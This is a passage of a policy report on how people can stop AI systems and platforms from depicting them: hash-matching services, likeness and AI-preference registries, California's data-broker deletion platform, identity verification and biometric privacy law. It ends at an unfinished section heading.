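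Hash matching is less reliable for videos. StopNCII.org uses MD5 for them, a cryptographic hash that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so a clip that a messaging app has recompressed will no longer match. SWGfL therefore suggests also submitting a few screenshots of the video. Perceptual methods for video exist. One that Facebook published alongside PDQ recognized every test clip after a change of format or bitrate, but it missed most clips after a five-second title screen was added.

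### A list that nobody has looked at

SWGfL never sees the pictures behind its hashes. To submit a hash, a user ticks two boxes in *Create Your Case*, declaring that they are the person shown and that they were over 18. Anyone could falsely declare that they are the person in a politician's campaign photo. By contrast, analysts look at each image at least three times before adding its hash to NCMEC's list of child sexual abuse material.

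A false submission can be caught later, when a company finds a matching post and someone looks at it. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, distinguishes in its draft rules between verified hashes, whose images someone confirmed as intimate image abuse when adding the hashes to a database, and unverified ones. Under its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the first match with an unverified hash is only a reason to suspect the post, and the company should review the post before acting. It may remove later matches automatically if it trusts its system enough. If the image behind a hash turns out not to be abusive, the company should try to get the hash deleted. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review when a company uses unverified hashes or sets a looser matching threshold,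 unless other technology confirms what the picture shows.

This arrangement allows some misuse at submission so that victims never have to show the picture to a stranger. It works because a reviewer can usually tell from the post alone that a campaign photo isn't intimate.

### What the law now requires

Joining either service was voluntary for companies until 2026, when the United States and the United Kingdom introduced duties to deal with intimate images.

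The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law, shares only its name with NCMEC's service. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and it made publishing non-consensual intimate images a federal crime. Section 3 gave websites and apps where users post content until May 19, 2026, to comply. They must give people a way to request removal, take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

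The Act's 48-hour removal deadline would be a clear improvement on some earlier practice. In 2025 NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 notices about explicit or exploitative images of children, and the images took 2.6 days on average to come down. But the Act doesn't require companies to search for an image until a victim has found and reported it. A cropped or mirrored copy is arguably not "identical", so the victim may have to report that copy too.

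The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing section 3 on the day of the deadline. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them. It also advised companies to give each request a tracking number and keep victims informed (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the law, also describes the first seizures of website domains under the act.

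The FTC's letters to the nudify companies show how far section 3 is from a rule about likeness. The FTC objected that the companies had no process for people to request the removal of images on their platforms, and JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) describes the same objection. A company could meet that objection by adding a removal form and still make new images of the same woman, though other parts of the Act, or other laws, may prohibit this.

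The UK went further by requiring companies to look for known images before anyone reports them. In May 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching, and the measure took effect on September 30. It covers large services at medium risk of intimate image abuse, and services at high risk if they are mainly pornographic, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) proposes a similar measure for large search engines. Companies should use a perceptual hash, though they may use a cryptographic one for video if their hash list supports nothing better. They should check existing public posts as well as new ones, and review at least every six months whether the threshold still sensibly balances misses against false matches.

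Ofcom aims for companies to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's, but a company can use another method if it proves that the method works equally well (*Detecting intimate image abuse*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) opened an enforcement program on September 9, with fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue, and partnered with SWGfL to share evidence for it. It also planned to consult by the end of the year on its own 48-hour removal rule. The program is too recent to show how many companies comply.

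The main change for victims is that a single submission should now lead to searches on many sites. An Ofcom official made that point in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*. In the same article, a person who works with survivors described women who feel they must search the internet for pictures of themselves. The new duty doesn't help a woman who hasn't yet found the picture, because she has nothing to hash.

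### Identifying a file and identifying a person

Likeness opt-outs could borrow a good deal from these services. If ten thousand people each wrote to twenty companies, the companies would have 200,000 requests to handle. With a shared list, people would make only ten thousand submissions, and a company that joined later would receive the earlier ones automatically. People would also not have to hand over the picture to anyone, which matters to those who have already lost control of it.

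AI developers can use such lists too. Park (2024), an OpenAI policy executive, told US senators that the company checked image uploads across all its products against Take It Down's hashes, except for customers who met strict conditions. This check stops users from giving the model a listed picture to alter, but it recognizes only listed pictures.

That limit is the main reason hash-sharing can't serve as a likeness opt-out. A PDQ hash identifies a picture's layout, so the hashes of two photos of the teacher in different poses differ about as much as those of photos of two strangers. If the pupil generates twenty pictures of her, each needs its own hash, and she can submit only the ones she has a copy of. He can also make a new picture faster than she can report one. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook diagram that arranges matching methods from those that compare files to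 those that compare meaning. PDQ is near the file end, one step beyond MD5, and machine-learning methods are at the other end.

StopNCII.org takes only nude or sexual images, so she can't add ordinary photos such as her staff portrait to its list. Even if it accepted them, the pupil could avoid a match by cropping the portrait before uploading it or by using another photo.

A face embedding would cover the new pictures because it identifies the person, but a match would be weaker grounds for removal. Almost nobody has a good reason to post an intimate picture that its subject has reported, so a company can usually remove it once a reviewer has confirmed what it is. The teacher's face also appears in the school's newsletter and her friends' wedding albums, where a match wouldn't show whether she objects. Companies would need some further test, such as whether the picture is sexual or synthetic,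 and each test would add errors. A stolen list would also be more dangerous, because a face embedding could help someone find her in any photo, while a PDQ hash helps them find only copies of one picture.

SWGfL has not announced a trial of face matching. It plans to pilot a "Global Clearing Centre" in 2026 that would automate the reporting of intimate images between charities in different countries, but the system would still depend on reports of known images. YouTube's likeness detection is closer to what the teacher needs because it searches by face, but it covers only YouTube and requires a government ID and a selfie video, neither of which StopNCII.org requires.

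## Shared registries of AI preferences

A registry of AI preferences records people's wishes, such as that no AI system imitate their voice, in a place where many developers can read them. This is broader than a hash list, which identifies existing pictures. To act on a wish, a developer has to look it up by web link, name, email address or face. The choice of lookup key largely determines whom a registry can help, and the registries with the most users so far have keys that suit artworks and marketing databases better than faces.

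### Spawning's list of links

Spawning, a company whose founders include the musician Holly Herndon, launched a search tool called Have I Been Trained in September 2022. It searched LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.85 billion image links with captions, from which Stability AI had taken the training data for Stable Diffusion. Visitors could type a name or upload a picture, then flag any results they wanted developers to leave out of training data. Spawning added the flagged links to its Do Not Train registry. Website owners could also register a domain, which covered every picture on the site.

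LAION-5B contains only the web addresses where its compilers found images, so anyone who wants to train on it must first download the images. The registry can be applied at that stage. The developer sends its list of links to Spawning's service, which marks each link that someone has registered, directly or through its domain, and the developer skips the marked links. Spawning also released a free software package that ran this check during the download.

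Stability AI promised in December 2022 to honor the registry when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 Spawning had counted 80 million excluded images, some of them through arrangements with platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock. Those images would have made up about 1.4% of LAION-5B if all of them had been in it. The total later passed a billion. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, began to show how many of a dataset's links were on the registry, but the display does not remove those links. Stability AI did not publish the training data for Stable Diffusion 3, so outsiders could not confirm that it had kept its promise.

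There is little evidence about how much the registry matters now. In June 2026, the law firm Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) still listed ai.txt, a related Spawning tool, among the competing ways to state AI preferences. Website owners put the ai.txt file on their own sites. Its listing is not evidence that any developer consulted the registry for a recent model, and developers rarely disclose how they filter training data. By 2024, Spawning had begun to assemble a large collection of public-domain images for training. That collection avoids most copyright disputes, but a public-domain photo can still show someone who never agreed to be depicted.

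### Photos that other people posted

An illustrator who registers her portfolio site covers much of her work, because she decides where it first appears. An actor has no such control over photos of her face, because photographers, studios, magazines and fans have taken and posted most of them. If she registers only her own website, a developer who checks links against the registry will not find most of those photos listed.

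| Photo | Who posted it | Is the link covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait on her own site | The actor | Yes, through the domain | Skipped |
| The same portrait on a fan's blog | A fan | No | Downloaded |
| Picture from a film premiere | A magazine | No | Downloaded |
| Still from a film | The studio | No | Downloaded |

The second row is a failure even as copyright protection, because the same picture isn't blocked at a different address. The other two rows show photos that the actor probably doesn't own and might never find.

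Skipping some of the actor's photos isn't enough, since Verma and colleagues estimated that older models needed only a few hundred to imitate a celebrity. If a dataset holds 2,000 photos of her and 100 are on sites she controls, registering those sites leaves 1,900, and the model will probably still learn her face. She could search for the others and flag them one by one, but the next dataset might use new links.

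The registry would fail the teacher in a different way. She could ask the school to register its domain, and a developer might then skip her staff portrait. But the pupil can still save the portrait and upload the file without the link.

Some proposals identify a work by a code computed from it instead of by a link. In a presentation published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, two speakers suggested attaching each refusal to the work's "fingerprint" and storing it in public registries. Because a fingerprint doesn't depend on where the file is posted, it could identify the copy on the fan's blog. Like a PDQ hash, it would still miss the premiere picture.

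### The Human Consent Registry

The Human Consent Registry is a more direct attempt to let people state how AI may use their faces and voices. RSL Media (2026), a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, introduced the underlying Human Consent Standard on May 12, 2026, and let people reserve a personal identifier, the Consent ID. The registry opened on June 23 with an event at the European Parliament. The organization has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation, partly to make clear that it doesn't sell licenses.

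RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026) describes a registry that works in four steps: register, declare, encode and verify. A person first registers for free by activating a Consent ID and proving who they are, either directly or through a representative such as an agent or union. They then declare how AI systems may use their identity, which covers name, image, likeness, voice, movement and other personal attributes. The registry encodes the declaration as a signal that software can read. In the last step, an AI company checks the registry before using the person's identity. At launch the registry handled only identity, with creative works, fictional characters and trademarks to follow.

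A person chooses among three permission levels, which RSL Media compares to a traffic light. Green allows the use, red prohibits it, and yellow allows it on conditions such as payment or credit. Yellow suits the actor, who may want to license some uses and refuse others. RSL Media doesn't negotiate on anyone's behalf, so a company that finds a yellow entry has to contact the actor or her agent. According to its chief executive, Nikki Hexum, a person's entry should also include a safe way to reach them. Contacting the person is reasonable for a studio planning a film, but an image generator has to answer a user's prompt within seconds, so it would have to treat yellow as red or ignore it.

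Venable's lawyers worried about a different use of the yellow setting. Studios and distributors have more bargaining power than most performers and could require broad AI permissions as a condition of work. The registry would then accurately record permissions that the performer had little freedom to refuse. Venable also advised agents to add contract terms requiring them to keep their clients' entries up to date, which suggests that maintaining an entry takes ongoing work. The actor has staff who can do this, but the teacher would have to remember to do it herself.

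#### How a developer would find a declaration

The new standard extends the RSL Standard, a format in which publishers state how AI systems may use their web content and on what terms. Before a crawler (a program that collects web pages) downloads anything from a site, it is supposed to read the site's robots.txt, a text file that lists what it may fetch. Under the RSL Standard, this file can also point to the publisher's terms. Eckart Walther, another co-founder, told The Verge that AI systems can discover Human Consent declarations through robots.txt too. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Rsl media human consent standard* (2026) quotes him as saying that the older standard usually applies to content at a specific address, while the new one applies to the identity itself, "wherever it appears".

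Those two features are hard to combine. The actor can put a notice in the robots.txt file on her own site, but a crawler that finds her photo on a fan's blog reads the blog's file, which the fan controls and which probably doesn't mention her. The declaration is meant to cover the photo anyway. heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* explains that the standard doesn't tie a declaration to any one file, website or platform. But the developer can't apply the declaration to the photo without first identifying her in it.

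If a caption gives a person's name, the developer can look it up in the registry, and a company that runs a hosted model can do the same with a name in a prompt. This already helps the actor if the registry holds every spelling of her name. To help the teacher, the registry would also need a way to distinguish her from other women with the same name.

An uploaded photo usually has no caption. According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*, the registry's form asks for details such as a person's name, profession, and website or social media account. Neither the launch announcements nor the foundation's home page describes a stored photo, face embedding or voice sample that a developer could use to match an unnamed face or voice. The draft specification was public but unfinished when heise covered the standard in May, so a later version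 may add one. Unless it does, a company that receives the teacher's photo from her pupil cannot look her up from the photo alone, even if she has registered and chosen red.

#### Who has agreed to check

AI systems can ignore a declaration, although RSL Media's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written before the launch, promised estates a format that "AI systems cannot ignore". At the Parliament event, Blanchett conceded that a registry "will not solve all the problems overnight" (quoted in Henning, *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament*). AI companies would have to agree to follow the preferences, and she suggested that the records could later give regulators evidence against companies that don't.

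No major AI developer has publicly committed to consulting the registry. After the change of name, Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* listed twelve supporters: CAA, the Music Artists Coalition and ten people from the film industry. The company closest to an AI developer in the June announcement was Flawless, which makes AI tools for film editing and dubbing. Its co-chief executive praised the registry but didn't promise to check it. The older RSL Standard has, by its own count, the support of more than 1,500 organizations, including publishers, brands and technology companies, but their support concerns terms for web content and doesn't commit them to honoring people's requests about their likenesses.

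The foundation hasn't announced how many people have enrolled, either. This matters less than the missing developers, since even ten million entries would protect no one if developers didn't check them. But a large list might persuade developers to start checking, and the endorsements seem designed to encourage people to enroll. Venable expected responsible companies to join voluntarily to protect their reputations. The early record of other voluntary systems gives that prediction some support, since Stability AI promised to use Spawning's registry after artists protested. It also suggests that companies under public pressure will make promises first, and that outsiders may struggle to check whether companies keep them.

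RSL Media's founders argue in their FAQ that "Standards come first. Laws follow." They cite Creative Commons licenses and YouTube's Content ID as systems that creators or companies adopted before the law caught up. Neither is a close parallel. Creative Commons licenses rest on existing copyright law, so anyone who ignores their conditions risks infringement. Content ID works because YouTube runs both the matching software and the site that hosts the videos. The Human Consent Registry has no control over AI companies, and the legal right behind it varies from place to place. Venable notes that the US has no federal right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's identity, and that state laws differ greatly. An entry in the registry could help someone prove in court that they had refused, but it doesn't give them a new ground for suing, though bills in Congress could change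 this.

Even willing developers would have to decide which registry to trust. A month after the Human Consent Registry opened, Authentic Interactions (2026) launched the Digital Likeness Directive, another open standard for controlling AI recreations of people. Venable counted five other approaches to AI permissions, most of them designed for websites or works. If an actor prohibits depiction in one registry and allows it on terms in another, a developer could follow either in good faith. The usual remedy would be a rule that the strictest or most recent entry wins, but someone would have to make that rule, and it would work only if developers checked every registry.

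### California's single deletion request

California has solved several of these problems for personal data held by data brokers, which are companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The state's Delete Act of 2023 required the California Privacy Protection Agency to build one place where residents could ask all registered brokers to delete their records. The agency opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, in January 2026. Residents can now send a single request to more than 500 registered brokers instead of finding and writing to each one.

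The request works by matching identifiers. Suppose the teacher lives in California. She proves that she is a resident and enters details such as her name, date of birth, postal code, email addresses and phone numbers, which the platform hashes. A broker downloads the lists that correspond to the data it holds, formats and hashes its own records in the same way, and looks for matching hashes. If the hash of an email address in its files equals one on the list, the broker has found her record and must delete the personal information attached to it, apart from exempt data. The broker learns little about people who aren't already in its files, but the list isn't anonymous, because someone could hash a set of likely phone numbers and look for matches.

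Starting August 1, 2026, the Act requires brokers to visit the platform at least once every 45 days and to act on the requests within 45 days of receiving them. A request that arrives just after a broker's visit could therefore need about 90 days to take full effect. After that, the broker must delete any newly acquired data about the requester at least every 45 days and may not sell or share it. The link registry has no equivalent duty, so it doesn't cover a photo reposted at a new address.

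A broker that can't verify a deletion request must at least treat it as a demand to stop selling or sharing the person's information. The agency's rules are similar when one identifier belongs to several people, such as a family's shared phone number. The broker must stop selling the data of everyone attached to that number, but doesn't have to delete it all. A likeness registry could treat uncertain matches similarly. A company unsure whether an uploaded face is the teacher's could refuse to edit the photo without treating the match as confirmed or penalizing the user.

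The Act also gives the agency ways to enforce a request. A broker that fails to delete owes $200 per request for each day of delay. Ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days would expose it to

$$1{,}000 \times 30 \times \$200 = \$6 \text{ million}$$

From January 1, 2028, brokers must also hire an independent auditor every three years to check that they comply. They must keep the audit reports for six years and give them to the agency within five business days of a request. DROP is good evidence that a state can build one channel to hundreds of firms and make them use it. But brokers have been processing requests for only a few months, and how thoroughly they delete data will be clearer once the audits begin.

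The teacher couldn't use DROP to stop the pupil. The platform covers brokers, and most AI image companies aren't brokers under the Act because they deal directly with their users. The Act also exempts some information that is already public, which may include a portrait on a school's website. The 45-day schedule, though fast enough for a database, is far too slow for an image generator, because the company would need the current list each time a user submits a prompt or a photo.

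### Looking up an unnamed face

The three systems make different demands on the person who registers and give them different powers in return.

| | Do Not Train registry | Human Consent Registry | California's DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup key | Image link or domain | Name and linked accounts; no described key for an unnamed face | Hashed details such as an email address |
| Reach | Developers who choose to check | Developers who choose to check; opened to people in the US and EU | All registered data brokers, for California residents |
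| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary; possible evidence in court | Legal duty, daily penalties, audits from 2028 |
| Cost to the person | Free, but they must find the links | Free; identity check and personal details | Free; proof of residence and personal details |

A likeness registry needs more than California's legal duties. Even if a law required AI companies to consult the Human Consent Registry every day, the teacher would have no protection against an uploaded photo unless the registry also had a key for her face.

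California's method of matching hashes doesn't work for faces. An email address is the same string of characters in every company's files, so its hash is the same too. Two photos of the teacher produce similar but not identical face embeddings, so their cryptographic hashes wouldn't match, and the software has to compare the embeddings themselves.

The registry could send each developer its face embeddings, the lists of numbers that a face recognition program computes from photos. Developers could then check faces quickly on their own servers, but each would hold biometric data about people who had asked not to be depicted, and a leak at any one developer would expose everyone in the registry. Different face recognition programs also compute different numbers for the same face, so an embedding from one program can't be compared with one from another. Developers would have to agree on a common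 program, or the registry would have to keep people's photos and compute new embeddings whenever the program changed.

Alternatively, the registry could keep the embeddings and do the matching itself. A developer would send it each uploaded face and get back a yes or no. The registered people's data would stay in one place, but the registry would receive faces from users' private photos, including the faces of people who have never heard of it. If AI companies handled ten million such photos a day, the registry would become one of the larger face recognition services in the world. Encrypted matching can hide the faces from the operator, but it requires more computing and a more complicated system.

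Either design would also require people to disclose more about themselves in order to refuse. Someone who registers a link or an email address discloses something companies can already find. The teacher would have to give the registry her face and prove that it is hers, because otherwise a stranger could register it and block pictures she wants. RSL Media's *About RSL* described the planned registry as a public database, which makes sense for songs and films because buyers need to find their owners. A public entry linking her name to her face would help the pupil more than it helped her, so a face registry would need to answer companies' queries without letting anyone browse it.

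## Verifying who is making the request

A registry that blocks faces has to know that each face belongs to the person who sent it. Identity proofing means checking that a requester is the person they claim to be, or a lawful representative of that person. For a likeness request it has to settle three separate questions:

- Is the requester a real person who is present now?
- Is this the person whose likeness the request covers?
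- If the requester is acting for someone else, do they have the authority to do so?

A fraudster can pass some of these tests and fail another. A deepfake of the actor played to a phone camera is not a live person. A stranger who shares the teacher's name is a live person but has a different face. An agent whom the actor dismissed last year is who he says he is, but he can no longer make requests for her.

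NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* divides ordinary identity proofing into three steps. The service collects documents and details that single out one person (resolution), checks that the documents are genuine and accurate (validation), and confirms that the person presenting them is the one they were issued to (verification). A company that blocks names in prompts needs the proven legal name this process produces, because otherwise anyone could ask it to block "Cate Blanchett". A company that blocks faces needs less, since the teacher could show that a face is hers by turning a camera on herself, without giving her name.

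### Checks in use

Existing systems use five kinds of proof, and some of them ask for much more than others.

| Check | What it proves | Whom it excludes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID and selfie video (YouTube) | A live face matches the photo on an official document | Under-18s, people without ID, people who can't risk giving their legal name | A forged document or fake video passes |
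| Face scan and spoken prompts (Sora characters, until April 2026) | The face and voice belong to someone present | The dead, and people unwilling to record themselves | A generated video passes |
| Control of an email, website or social account (registries) | The requester can log in | People with no established account | Someone hijacks the account or opens one in another person's name |
| Statement from an agency or union | A known organization vouches for the request | People without representation | The contract has ended, or the agent exceeds it |
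| Self-declaration (StopNCII.org) | The requester made a promise | Almost nobody | The requester lies |

YouTube's help pages give no error rates for its ID check. The best public evidence on this kind of check comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security tested anonymized commercial products. It tested document checks, selfie matching and liveness detection (whether a live person is in front of the camera) separately.

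Document checks did worst. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, six of the seven products fell short on security, usability or both. One wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones. The genuine documents came from only two US states, so a service that accepts passports and licenses from around the world may do worse.

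Software that compares a selfie with the photo on a document did better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 products met the department's minimum standards. But when the impostor belonged to a similar demographic group to the real person, the median product made 11 times as many false matches, and only seven products kept those errors to an acceptable level. An impostor who chooses whom to impersonate can often pick someone who looks like them.

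Liveness checks varied widely in effectiveness. Active checks ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive checks just analyze the video. Only one of 12 passive products met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That product let through 1.7% of attacks and turned away fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One of the six active products stopped every attack but turned away about 6% of genuine users.

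The importance of each weakness depends on what the company will block. Suppose a prankster forges an ID with the actor's name and his own photo. His selfie will match the forged document, so only the document check can stop him. If he gets through, a name-based list will block the actor's name, but a face-based system will check for the prankster's face, which does the actor no harm. To get control of the actor's face, he would need a document showing her photo and a fake video good enough to pass as her. The liveness check therefore matters more than the document check for face-based requests.

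Creators have asked why YouTube needs an ID. TechRadar pointed out that the company already has plenty of footage of their faces, and quoted a Reddit user who had access to the tool and decided not to use it. Footage on a channel doesn't prove that the channel's owner is the person shown, because a fan channel may consist entirely of clips of Bryan Cranston. A live selfie would solve that problem. The ID adds accountability, since YouTube then has the legal name of anyone who files false claims. YouTube says the check is there to guard against abuse.

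Sora verified people without the document. To create a character, the user recorded a short video while following prompts, including reading numbers aloud, and the app checked that the person was live. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, told Time (2025) that it got past Sora's safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours. The firm profits from such findings, but the result is plausible given how many liveness products failed the government's tests. A failure was also more serious in Sora than it would be on an opt-out list, because an impostor could give permission for pictures of someone rather than stop them.

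Proof through an account is only as good as the checks behind the account. NIST accepts control of some digital accounts, such as an online bank account, as a way to verify a person, but it expects the issuer of any evidence to have confirmed the customer's identity. Most social media accounts involve no such check. The Human Consent Registry asks for a website or social account on its form and tells people to verify their identity, but doesn't describe how. An account that the actor has used for ten years, with millions of followers, is good evidence. An account that someone opened yesterday in the teacher's name is nearly worthless as evidence, and she may have no older account to compare it with. NIST doesn't allow verification through personal questions that only the real person should be able to answer. For an actor, the answers to some of these questions, such as a mother's maiden name,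 are probably on Wikipedia.

### People who can't pass

Strict identity checks shut out people with valid requests. About 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*, and many of them are children whose births were never registered. Others, such as performers with stage names and people who have recently married, have documents that don't match the name they use. YouTube warns that verification can fail when the name on a Google payment profile differs from the name on the ID.

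Someone in hiding, such as a woman who has left a violent partner, may have an ID but good reason not to hand it over. YouTube uses her legal name to fill in removal requests. Where several people have enrolled through one channel, it also displays her name beside the videos that match her, where everyone with access can read it. YouTube's staff may also see a still from her selfie video when they review a request.

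Verification also needs to be quick. YouTube's process can take five days, which is reasonable for someone who enrolls in advance but too slow for someone who has just found a sexual deepfake of themselves. US law gives a website 48 hours to take such a deepfake down.

NIST's guidelines offer some ways around these problems. Services should let trained staff, called trusted referees, decide unusual cases, and let another person vouch for an applicant. A head teacher could do this for the teacher, or a shelter worker for a woman in hiding. An expired document can still count. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* also requires services to give people an easy way to complain about a wrong refusal and to collect only the minimum personal information. NIST wrote these rules for government services and others that adopt them, so a registry for likenesses has no duty to follow them. Referees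 would be expensive for a free registry with millions of entries, though it would need them only for the cases that automated checks reject.

### Acting for someone else

A representative has to prove both their own identity and their connection to the person depicted. The connection is usually harder to prove because no general database records who represents whom.

According to Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness*, performers with an agent, guild or manager can send requests to the Human Consent Registry through an approved pathway. This is efficient because an agency knows its clients' identities and can enroll hundreds of them. But the registry then depends on the agency to notice when a client leaves, and an agency that earns commission on licenses has a reason to prefer "allowed with terms" to "prohibited". Sending a confirmation directly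 to the performer would catch both problems.

YouTube verifies the identity of the depicted creator once. After that, anyone with a manager's or editor's role on the creator's channel can review matches and report videos on the creator's behalf without further checks. The creator doesn't need to show YouTube a contract, and removing someone's role ends their authority. An angry editor could still file bad requests until the channel's owner removed that editor, but the owner would know whom to remove. An image generator could use the same arrangement for actors and their agents.

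Some people can't appoint an agent to make the request for them. A parent who asks a company not to depict a young child has to show that they are the parent, usually with a birth certificate, and a guardian needs a court order. Public offices already do similar checks for records. The State of Minnesota (2026), for example, requires proof of parenthood before it releases data about a minor. The check takes time, and it doesn't establish that the parent is acting in the child's interest. A 16-year-old may object to pictures that a parent is making, so a company should accept objections from teenagers too, as NCMEC does when it lets minors use Take It Down themselves.

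Someone making a request on behalf of a dead person has to prove both the death and a right that survived it. NIST requires services to check death records so that nobody can enroll with a dead relative's documents. For an estate's request, the same check should confirm the death, and the company then needs evidence of who now holds the rights, which may not be the closest relative. Biometric Update describes how Robin Williams's daughter publicly pleaded with fans to stop sending her AI videos of him. But press reports in 2015 described a trust in which Williams had left the rights to his name and likeness to a charitable foundation and barred commercial use for 25 years after his death. A company could reasonably accept a daughter's objection without settling who owns the rights. It should ask for legal proof before it accepts permission from anyone, because the wrong relative can permit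 pictures that the real rightsholder would have refused.

### When to accept a doubtful request

Every rule for verifying identity refuses some genuine requests, which leaves people open to being depicted against their wishes. It also accepts some false requests, which block pictures that the people depicted never objected to. For example, a politician's opponent could try to block satire by posing as the politician, and a business could try to block images of a rival's spokesperson in the same way.

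Copyright law has the longest record of what happens when companies act on requests from strangers. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that promptly removes material after a valid notice avoids liability for hosting it. This gives the website a reason to remove material before checking the request. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of over 1,800 requests from an archive of 108 million, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. About one in 25 targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter had features that cast doubt on their validity. Most of the senders used automated systems, so these figures mainly reflect carelessness and don't measure how often people lie about who they are.

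Deliberate abuse also happens. In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady for filing false copyright notices against video creators and demanding money to withdraw them. He settled for $25,000 and apologized. YouTube has estimated in its copyright reports that more than 6% of the videos named through its public form were targets of likely false ownership claims, with a much lower rate in tools that only vetted rightsholders can use. Vetting probably explains part of the difference, though people who qualify for the restricted tools also have more to lose. US law requires senders of copyright notices to declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act, but Brady's case suggests that this declaration alone doesn't deter someone determined to lie.

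None of this means that every likeness request needs the strictest check, because the harm from each kind of mistake depends on what the company would block. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is genuine, $H_f$ the harm of granting a false one and $H_r$ the harm of refusing a genuine one. Granting does less harm on average when

$$p > \frac{H_f}{H_f + H_r}$$

The harms in this table are invented to show how the rule behaves.

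| What granting the request would do | $H_f$ | $H_r$ | Grant if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one reported sexual picture | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Refuse edits to uploaded photos of one private person's face | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Block a politician's name in all prompts | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Allow other users to depict the person | 99 | 1 | 99% |

The first row supports StopNCII.org's decision to rely on a ticked box, since a false report of a sexual picture does almost no harm. The figure in the third row depends heavily on how much weight one gives to satire and news, and someone who cares less about them would choose a lower one. People can disagree about the numbers and still accept that a single standard for all four requests would be a mistake, because it would be too strict for the victim or too loose for the politician.

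Companies can also grant a temporary block before they finish verifying someone. An image generator could block the teacher's face for two weeks after a quick selfie check, then make the block permanent once she completes a fuller check or a referee approves her. This would spare a real victim the five-day wait and limit an impostor's block to two weeks. The company would need to limit repeat requests after a failed check, or the impostor could keep renewing the block.

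### The law on stored faces

A service that checks uploads for the teacher's face has to store a template of it, usually an embedding. A template is more sensitive than a password because she can't change her face after a leak, and researchers have reconstructed recognizable portraits from embeddings.

YouTube keeps the selfie video, legal name and template in an internal database for up to three years after the person last signed in, and deletes them if the person turns the feature off. Details from the ID go into a separate payments profile. YouTube asks separately for permission to use the templates to improve its detection models, and people can refuse and still enroll. When creators submit IDs or videos to unlock advanced channel features, Google deletes them within two years.

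In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The most useful exception here is explicit consent, which the person can withdraw at any time. An ordinary photo doesn't count as biometric data until software processes it in a way that allows or confirms identification. A registered person can consent when she enrolls, but software that looks for her has to analyze every face in each photo, including those of people who may not have consented.

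YouTube relies on consent for people who enroll and on "legitimate interests" for scanning other faces in uploads. Legitimate interests can justify using ordinary personal data under the GDPR, but they aren't among Article 9's exceptions. YouTube's position therefore seems to depend on arguing that a scan it discards at once doesn't identify anyone. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, takes a different view in its guidelines. It considers it unlawful for a hotel to use cameras to recognize VIP guests who have agreed to it, unless every other guest the cameras scan has also agreed. An AI company that checked uploads against a list of opt-outs would be doing much the same thing. A law authorizing such checks could fix the problem, since Article 9 also has an exception for substantial public interest.

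Illinois has the strictest well-known biometric privacy rules in the US. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry, but not photographs themselves. A company must publish a schedule for deleting the data, and must delete it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Before it collects anything, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the data. People can sue without waiting for a regulator and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, each person can recover only once, instead of once per scan.

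Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois act about suggested photo tags, so companies take the risk seriously. An AI company can't ask strangers in uploaded photos to sign a release. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), however, a US appeals court ruled that the act didn't cover the face signatures Facebook had computed for people without accounts, because the company couldn't identify anyone from them. The ruling helps a company that checks a face against a list and discards it when nothing matches, but not one that keeps the results.

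### Matching an encrypted face

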